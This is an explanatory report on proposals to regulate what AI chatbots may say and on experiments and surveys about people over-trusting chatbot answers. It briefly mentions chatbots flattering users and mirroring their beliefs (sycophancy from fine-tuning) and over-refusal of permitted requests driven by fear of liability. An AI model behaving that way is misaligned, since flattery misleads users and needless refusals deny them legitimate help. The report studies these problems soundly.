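# Regulating what AI systems may express, and public over-trust in their outputs

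## AI expression, over-trust and the kinds of rule proposed

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have begun asking chatbots about their health, politics and marriages, and lawmakers in many countries now debate whether to limit what these programs may produce. Those who favour limits mostly argue that the public understands these systems poorly, believes them too readily and comes to harm. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, gave another reason in a July 2025 radio interview, quoted in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025): "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence." Opponents answer that somebody would have to decide what is acceptable, and that no government or company can do so for people who disagree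 about religion, politics, insult and intimacy.

An *output* is whatever an AI system produces in reply to a user, here mostly text. Its *expressive content* is the assertions, judgments, pretences and depictions it contains. A *refusal* is an output in which the system declines the user's request, and *over-refusal* is refusing a request that the governing rule permits.

### How a model produces an answer

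A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney". This step does not check whether the resulting sentence is true. Developers now add web search and train models to work through intermediate steps before answering. Both help, but models can still give wrong answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, consider these errors hard for users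 to detect because they can be as fluently written as correct answers.

Developers can steer a chatbot's outputs at several stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in order. They first collect text for training, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Training on this text produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave much like an assistant. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it on examples they have chosen or by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from fine-tuning. Sycophancy, a known fault in which outputs tend to flatter users and mirror their beliefs, also comes from this stage, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), which experts prepared for the organisation's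 member governments.

Developers also write instructions in plain language. A system prompt is a standing text that the company running a chatbot supplies to the model with every conversation, and most providers keep theirs confidential. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, give the example of an instruction to avoid content about real public figures when a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. If the model ranks the instruction above the request, it should refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a much longer document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and is used in training and testing them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hard rules apply to everyone, while users and business customers can override defaults. For example, a user who asks for a comic roast of himself should get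 one despite the default against abuse, but the model should not help a user with a bomb however he words the request.

Written instructions appeal to regulators because anyone can read them, but models do not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation that arises in use. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such texts achieve. They warn that legislation regulating the text does not necessarily regulate the model's behaviour.

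Filters are separate programs that check what the user typed or what the model produced, and block some of it. They are part of the finished product, called the system, rather than part of the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models. Two products that use the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they let through. The Council of Europe warns that disproportionate filters can become censorship and that neglected ones can help hate speech spread.

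*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no neutral underlying model for a developer or state to distort. On its account, a model's stance builds up in layers, from the training text through fine-tuning and the system prompt to the live conversation, and somebody made choices at each layer. Even if one doubts the wider theory, a country that passes no law about AI outputs still has rules about them, because companies write them. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, in a position paper on disinformation, describes AI companies' usage policies as a form of private speech governance.

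### Four kinds of expressive content

Debates about what AI "may say" tend to group together kinds of output that raise quite different problems. The simplest kind is *factual assertion*. For example, a woman asks how long she has to appeal against a parking fine, and an AI system answers "You have 30 days" when her city allows 14. Anyone can check the answer against the public record, and because of the mistake she misses the deadline and has to pay the fine.

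Suppose she asks whether her country should bring back conscription, and the output is "On balance, yes." That is an *opinion on a contested matter*, which no record settles. Calling it biased, as people often do, implies a standard from which it deviates, and Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that general conversation has no such standard.

*Emotional or self-describing talk* includes lines such as "I missed you yesterday," which reads as a report on the program's own state that the user cannot check. Companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing emotional or social conversation, produce a lot of this kind of talk.

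*Offensive or political material* is a separate category. For example, an AI system might write a limerick portraying the president as a drunken donkey because a user asked for one. Many people would find it hurtful or disrespectful. Where the law still allows it, it counts as *lawful but offensive expression*.

Over-trust explains what went wrong with the parking fine but has almost nothing to do with the limerick, since the user knows that the president is not a donkey. There may be good reasons to ban the limerick, but over-trust is not one of them. Opinions and emotional talk fall between these two cases. Ibrahim and colleagues write that excessive reliance is harder to detect when people defer to a model on life choices or ethical judgements, because there is no benchmark for a correct answer, and that it may also matter more. Real outputs also mix different kinds of expression. In "I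 care about you, and you don't need those tablets", the emotional claim may well make the medical one more persuasive.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary of trust comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See's 2004 review of that work, *Trust in automation*, defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an output or adopting it, whether or not it is right. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An office worker with ten minutes left may paste in an answer that she half doubts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly notes that people may have to rely on current AI systems that they do not much trust.

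*Calibration* is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. *Over-trust* is trusting a system more than its reliability on the task warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They call the opposite error distrust, and illustrate it with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

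People over-trust a system when they believe it is more reliable than it is, so high trust can be accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 98 of 100 questions about tax deadlines correctly, and Amina believes it gets about 97 right. Her trust is very high and almost exactly accurate. She then asks the same chatbot about local bus times, where it gets only 60 of 100 right. She still believes it gets 97 right, so her trust now exceeds its reliability by 37 percentage points. If she acts on all 100 answers on each subject, she acts on two wrong answers about tax and forty about buses. Her neighbour Ben thinks chatbots are right about half the time on any subject. He under-trusts this one slightly on buses and badly on tax, and probably spends time looking up deadlines it has already given him correctly.

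Amina lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the whole machine. Chatbots make specificity hard to acquire because users type every question into the same text box and get answers in much the same tone, often with an expert's citations and assertive phrasing. Ibrahim and colleagues borrow the phrase "illusion of universal competence" to describe the result.

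The example also shows why over-trust is hard to measure. Its visible sign is that people adopt wrong outputs, which experiments such as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) look for. But Amina adopts two wrong answers about tax, where her trust is justified, and anyone who uses an imperfect source without checking everything will also adopt some wrong answers. Counting how often users agree with a system is unreliable too, because a user may have reached the same answer independently. Surveys are weaker still. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration by whether trust follows actual capability in the conditions that users meet, so a poll in which most people say they trust chatbots cannot show that they trust them too much.

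A better test varies how trustworthy the system is and checks whether people's reliance changes with it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical method. It fits a stricter definition of warranted trust, in which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Under that definition, someone who completely trusts every chatbot does not have warranted trust, even when using a good one.

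### Four types of rule

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states and sorted their provisions into six themes. Leaving aside data protection, these fit roughly into four types of rule. Some rules of these types are already in force. China regulates outputs nationally, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve US states that enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2026.

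A *disclosure rule* requires the operator to tell users something, most often that they are talking to a machine, but doesn't require any other change to the output. All twelve of those state laws contain one, in the form of a reminder repeated during the conversation.

A *content rule* requires or forbids particular outputs. One New York bill, described in JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, would bar chatbots from using personal pronouns, expressing opinions or simulating emotional relationships when the user is a minor. A bill can also require a chatbot to give the details of a crisis line after a user mentions suicide. JD Supra notes that an operator can set up and document a disclosure procedure, but complying with a ban on opinions means changing how the system generates text. To do that, the developer has to use fine-tuning, instructions and filters, which are unreliable.

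A *design rule* changes the service around the outputs but doesn't ban any particular output. It might require age checks, turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, or ban features that reward people for staying longer. Lawmakers have used design rules cautiously so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found no bill that required session limits or an automatic end to risky conversations.

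*Liability after harm* sets no rules in advance. Instead, a person who has suffered a loss sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay. As of 2025, US courts had largely left open whether developers are liable for what their assistants produce, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Liability can still affect outputs, because a company that fears being sued has a reason to make its chatbot refuse more requests, including ones that no law forbids.

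These types of rule overlap. A reminder that interrupts a conversation every hour is both a disclosure and compelled content, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that such duties raise free-speech questions. Scope is also hard to define. Some laws define a companion chatbot by its capabilities and others by its behavior, while some proposals use its maker's intent. A definition based on capabilities can cover a general assistant or a tutoring tool that nobody uses for company.

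### The argument for content rules

Content rules are where the two sides collide most directly. The case for them rests on five premises:

1. People misjudge AI outputs, above all by over-trusting them.
2. The misjudgement harms them.
3. Telling people about the problem does not cure it.
4. Rules on content would cure it, or at least reduce it.
5. Lawmakers can write such rules in a form that people of different cultures accept.

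Each premise can be false while the others are true. The first may be true for bus times and false for tax deadlines, so the usual claim that "the public" over-trusts "AI" is probably too general to be either true or false. The second is separate because many errors do no harm. Someone who believes the wrong release date for a film has misjudged an output but lost very little. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who had more at stake when they filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases.

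Much of the legal argument depends on premise 3. Human-rights law applies a *three-part test* to limits on expression: the limit must be set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* uses this test to assess state action on AI. If a one-line warning corrected people's judgement, a government would struggle to show that a ban was necessary. The case for content rules therefore depends on warnings failing, so opponents need them to work at least tolerably well.

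Even if warnings fail, content rules may not work either. The model may not comply, or the filter may block lawful requests along with harmful ones. People who know the state has vetted a chatbot may also trust its remaining errors more than before.

Premise 5 could mean one set of rules for everybody or separate rules for each country. Separate rules would require *localisation*, making a model answer differently by country, language or local law, and companies have begun to build for this. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that in the products it offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language or tone but never the substance or balance of facts, and that users will be told when the law has forced an omission. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI has also been working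 with the Abu Dhabi firm G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates' government, tuned to the local political outlook and speech restrictions. National versions do not remove the objection, though, because people within a country also disagree about religion and politics, and a national rule settles those disagreements in favour of whoever gets to write it.

That objection is more serious for some kinds of content than for others. Whether a driver has 14 or 30 days to appeal against a fine matters to hardly anyone's culture, and the worry about over-trust is strongest there. People may never agree about the limerick, but over-trust is barely a concern with it. The difficult cases are the opinion on conscription and the chatbot that said it "missed" its user, because people may well be misled by them and also disagree about what a better output would be.

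## How often people accept wrong answers from chatbots

The case for content rules assumes that people misjudge AI outputs. Researchers can test this fairly directly if they have questions with known answers, a chatbot whose mistakes they control, and a comparison group without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three such experiments, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

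### Reasoning puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave adapted their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little work. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first.

Each participant attempted seven puzzles. The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could ignore. They typed the final answers themselves. When a participant asked for help, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

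Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot and includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. There were probably many such people, because the planted error was the one people tend to make anyway. Participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

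People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. The second figure is about 14 percentage points lower than for people working alone, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, the whole drop came from the 53% on which people did open it, and their accuracy there must have fallen by about 27 points. So people adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, but only about 27 of those 80 replaced an answer they would otherwise have got right.

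The chatbot also made people surer of themselves. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average and those without at 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to be given more of the wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found it just as high when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, people were more often correct on the puzzles they felt surer about.

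How easily people were misled varied with their trust in AI and their reasoning ability. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation above average on a trust-in-AI questionnaire had about three and a half times the odds of adopting a wrong answer after opening the chat. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test was associated with odds about three quarters lower. The pooled data from all three experiments showed the same pattern. People answered the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, though, so some of the link with trust may be because relying on the assistant led them to report more trust in it.

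In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong chatbot answers they read, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Outside a laboratory, people often get neither. Someone who gets a wrong appeal deadline from a chatbot, for example, may not find out until the city rejects the appeal.

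### Film questions that a weak model gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. The researchers picked details that people seldom describe online, so that a model trained mostly on online text would have little information about them. They also picked a weak model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants never saw the model's name.

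The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that admissions of ignorance fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These numbers are all in the paper, but they come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% occurred in the second experiment and was the largest of the five. The accuracy figures combine the unpaid participants from the last three experiments, and only the third experiment measured confidence. In the third, people without AI admitted ignorance only 17% of the time, perhaps because the question about confidence encouraged them to guess. Admissions of ignorance still fell in all five experiments.

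In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without AI answered "I don't know" to 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. Those who could ask the AI answered "I don't know" to 2, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 extra wrong answers, about 30 replaced an "I don't know" and about 17 replaced a right answer.

Other participants in the same experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and were reminded of this rule at every question. Under that rule, anyone less than 50% sure should decline. Participants offered AI advice declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. Payment made people somewhat warier, since they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Payment raised admissions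 of ignorance by a similar amount with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a weaker effect among people with access to AI.

People can be misled by a chatbot they didn't choose to consult. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Unpaid participants declined 1% of the time and got 7% right.

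The drop in admissions of ignorance is less clearly a failure of judgment. Someone who has just received an answer from a source that is usually right has good reason to give that answer. Marcoccia and colleagues used a bad model so that nobody could explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know the tool was unreliable, so delegating may well have seemed sensible to them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether admissions of ignorance fall as far when the advice is usually correct. The lost right answers are harder to explain as sensible delegation, because there people gave up something they knew or could have worked out.

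### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Both teams attribute much of the effect to fluency. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. Fluency is a reasonable guess, but neither set of experiments tests it, because the planted answers were all fluent and there were no clumsy ones for comparison. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of the output at a time.

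*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. The model's confidence is the probability it gave to the answer it chose, which researchers can read but users normally can't see. The study's 301 participants had to estimate from the text alone how likely each answer was to be right. In the example used to explain the method, the model gives its answer a probability of 46% and the reader puts it at 95%.

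In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants generally overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. The researchers then had the models produce explanations in three lengths and with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the explanation's opening matched the model's confidence, with doubtful phrasing where confidence was low and firm phrasing where it was high.

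The models in that study are old (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and a reader who expected a normally reliable system was bound to overestimate them. The result about wording still holds, because it compares people reading about the same kinds of question. It suggests that readers overestimate the models partly because the text leaves out information that the model has. Wording that conveys this information varies with each answer, unlike the fixed disclaimer that many chatbots show under every output.

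Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, points out in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that people convey confidence through tone of voice, facial expression and posture, which most AI systems lack. Without these cues, readers seem to assume that the system is confident. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) showed participants a series of choices about which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers presented some choices as another person's and others as a robot's, but generated both from the same data so that accuracy and speed matched. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

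Participants also took faster responses as a sign of greater confidence, for the person and even more for the robot. This is sensible with people, since hesitation often means doubt. Speed is a much poorer guide to a chatbot's confidence because it depends on things like server load and output length.

People again rated the machine as more confident than a person when the task was to say which of two countries has more people. The difference was not reliable when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which hints that people are less inclined to assume a machine is certain when the answer is more subjective. That would be mildly reassuring about AI opinions on matters such as conscription, though naming an expression is very different from giving political advice. A further experiment traced the effect to expectations. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices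 right and another get 54%. Afterwards both performed equally well, but people still rated the first as more confident. None of these agents was a chatbot, and Colombatto and Fleming mostly measured how confident the machine seemed rather than whether people would adopt its answer.

A chatbot's friendly tone may also lead people to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half of the time. Half of the participants saw the answers in neutral prose. The others saw the same content with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser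 extension recorded which pages they opened.

Participants were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came from the warm chatbot. The coefficient of 0.72 (p = .030) corresponds to roughly double the odds. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, p = .057), and the effect was not significant when right and wrong answers were combined. The safer reading is that warmth may raise agreement in general. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. This is compatible with more agreement on wrong answers, because each question had four options and a person could reject the chatbot's wrong answer but still pick another wrong one. The neutral chatbot was not very cold, scoring 4.8 out of 7 for warmth against 5.7 for the warm one. The experiment did not test whether warmth also makes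 people emotionally dependent.

People may also accept a chatbot's answers to save effort, but the evidence is mixed. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Hurried participants opened the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, against 54% without the time limit. If they used it mainly as a shortcut, they would probably have opened it more often, although typing a question takes time too. The time limit had a larger effect on how often people corrected the chatbot's wrong answers. In the pooled data, hurried people who read a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit.

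Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on habit than on the effort a particular question demands. In the warmth experiment, 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none for any. Those who trusted chatbots checked less. Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, probably in part because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. People who tended to consult a second AI source were more accurate. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

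### When deference pays

Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrendering to an AI's judgment is "not inherently irrational", and Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational. Opponents of content rules can use these concessions to argue that if chatbots are mostly right, people who follow them will mostly be right too, so a high rate of acceptance is no sign of a problem.

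The first puzzle experiment contains enough to work out how reliable an assistant has to be before people do better with it than without it. If the assistant is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people with access to it score 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) per cent on average. People working alone score 45.8. The two are equal when *p* is 14.3 divided by 39.5, or about 36%. (The rounded changes in the paper's abstract, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, give 37.5%.)

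The threshold is this low because people working alone got more puzzles wrong than right, which left more answers for a good assistant to correct than for a bad one to spoil. The assistant in the experiments was right about half of the time, well above the threshold, and access to it helped. In the second experiment, participants without a time limit scored 52% with the assistant and 47% without it. This benefit complicates using these experiments as proof that people rely on chatbots too much.

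The better people reason on their own, the more accurate an assistant must be to improve their answers. The same calculation for the third experiment shows how much this threshold changes when people have a reason to try harder.

| Group | Correct alone | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
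| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The thresholds for the third experiment are rough because the scores for working alone rest on a single puzzle per person. But the last row is consistent with the result that, with payment and feedback, people who had the assistant that was wrong half the time scored 63%, about the same as without it.

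Current models easily clear any of these thresholds on puzzles like these. Researchers now have to make a deliberate effort to get wrong answers. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to make mistakes, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose a weak model and obscure questions. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier models had failed, but found that newer models could answer most of them. Planted error rates of 50% or nearly 100% are far higher than someone using a 2026 model would encounter on reasoning puzzles.

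Suppose an assistant is right on 98 puzzles out of 100, and people accept its answers at the rates from the first experiment. On average, they would accept between one and two of the two wrong answers and reject about 7 of the 98 right ones, so they would lose more than four times as much from too little trust as from too much. The two losses are equal when the assistant is right about 92% of the time. This is only an illustration, since acceptance rates might well change as people got used to a better assistant, but it shows that the same behaviour can be over-trust with one system and under-trust with another.

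The design of the experiments also limits what they can establish about over-trust. Participants probably expected correct answers because the products they knew are usually right. The researchers then gave them a secretly unreliable system and, in most conditions, never told them when it had failed. High acceptance under these circumstances is good evidence that people often miss individual errors, but weak evidence that their everyday trust is too high.

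Supporters of regulation can reply that a good average does little to help users who cannot tell which answers are wrong. The puzzle experiments partly support this. In the first, people accepted right answers 13 points more often than wrong ones. In the second, which had no time limit, the difference was only 6 points. With payment and feedback it grew to about 35 points, so people can do considerably better than they usually do. But people can check a puzzle answer by reasoning, for example by adding five cents to $1.05, whereas they cannot work out the colour of a uniform in a film they have not seen.

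However, the reply does not fully answer the rationality objection. If a chatbot is more reliable than its user and the user cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, accepting them all is still the best policy short of checking elsewhere. Opponents of regulation have a weaker case when people can decline to answer. The thresholds above count only right answers, and people who don't get a reasoning puzzle right usually get it wrong. In the film experiments, people without the advice often said "I don't know", and the advice turned most of those responses into errors. A patient who is unsure whether two medicines mix can leave the question open and ask a pharmacist. If a chatbot replaces her doubt with a wrong answer, she is worse off than with no chatbot, so it has to be right much more often before relying on it makes sense.

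The objection also depends on the chatbot being reliable on the kind of question being asked, which an average over all questions cannot guarantee. Marcoccia and colleagues put their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. The models were often right on five of them. The sixth was what vehicle a character named Monica drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the right answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 said she drives a scooter, Gemini said she takes the bus or uses her ex-husband's Fiat, and Claude named a different Toyota and cited a car database. All three answers included as much supporting detail as the correct ones, and a user who had just received five good answers would have had little reason to doubt the sixth.

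## What the public knows about chatbots and whether warnings help

A user who knows that chatbots sometimes invent details might doubt a confident answer about a film character's car. Governments that prefer not to regulate content often hope to spread that knowledge through on-screen notices or school lessons. Whether this works depends on what people already know and whether knowing more changes what they do.

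### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the American think tank Searchlight Institute and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers about how chatbots function. While 86% knew that chatbots write text to answer questions, only 28% chose the right description of how they do it, which is by guessing which words should come next from learned patterns. That is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Another 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing correctly and 44% choosing the database.

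Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers too much. This is plausible, but Mishra gives no evidence that the people who chose the database were more trusting. The mistake is also understandable, because many chatbots now search the web before answering, and a user who has watched one list its sources has some reason to think it looked the answer up. People can also judge how reliable something is without knowing how it works. For example, most of us have a rough idea of how often weather forecasts are wrong, though few of us could explain how meteorologists produce them.

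It probably matters more whether people know that chatbots make things up. Mishra concludes that half the public does not, because only 51% picked the right meaning of "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fabrications. But 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, which is a reasonable guess at unfamiliar jargon. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about the word and the fact separately. It found that 46.6% of Americans had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, but a majority knew that it can give wrong answers. A notice saying that a chatbot may make mistakes therefore repeats what most readers already know.

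### How far people say they trust the answers

Surveys of trust seem to contradict one another. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found fairly high trust in chatbots. Each person rated chatbots and five other sources of information on two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
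|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. They trusted newspapers and television less than chatbots, and social media much less.

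These numbers probably overstate how much the British public trusts chatbots. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for online studies. In their sample, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot, while a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which they cite, put use at 58%. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, so a sample with too many users will overstate trust. Using chatbots may increase trust, or people who already trust them may use them more.

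American polls suggest much more suspicion. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked how much of the time people can trust AI-generated information, 4% answered almost all of the time, 18% most of the time and 51% only some of the time. A year later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more and still trusted it little.

Part of the gap between the two countries comes from differences between the questions. A man who thinks AI is right only some of the time could truthfully tell Enock and Margetts that he trusts it "somewhat", so he would count as a doubter in the American poll and a truster in the British one. Some of the gap between countries may well reflect real differences in trust. In the 2025 Trust Barometer of the public-relations firm Edelman, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United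 States. But the question was about AI in general, so the answers may reflect feelings about employers, technology companies and the government as well as beliefs about whether chatbots are accurate.

### Why people follow a source they say they distrust

Low trust in polls is hard to square with the puzzle experiments, in which people adopted about 80% of the wrong answers they read. One explanation is that the people who distrust chatbots and the people who follow them are often different people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and about half of them used chatbots. Results from the same survey in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) show that 76% of non-users stayed away at least partly because they did not trust chatbots to be accurate, and 45% called this a major reason. Put together,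 these figures mean that roughly two in five American adults both avoid chatbots and doubt their accuracy. Those people lower the national average for trust, but they cannot over-trust a chatbot they never open. (They may still rely on other AI outputs, since 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.)

Even regular users can doubt chatbots in general and still accept nearly every answer they get, without being confused. Suppose a woman believes that one answer in ten is wrong. When a chatbot tells her that the pharmacy closes at six, she can't tell from her general doubt whether this answer is one of the wrong ones. She can phone the pharmacy, ignore the answer or accept it, and accepting it is the least trouble. Enock and Margetts similarly suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

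Users may also believe that they will notice the errors. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 29% of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of those users, 56% were confident that they could tell true answers from false ones. The poll did not test whether they could, and Shaw and Nave's participants were no less confident after a wrong answer than after a right one.

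None of these surveys measured how often the chatbots were right, so they cannot show how much over-trust there is. They do suggest that most people have already heard that a chatbot can be wrong. Very few people, though, will know how often a chatbot is wrong about the thing they want to know. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the usual test scores for models mean little to everyday users, and suggest simplified summaries of how well a model can be expected to perform.

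### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The most common legal remedy only requires people to be told that AI is involved. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

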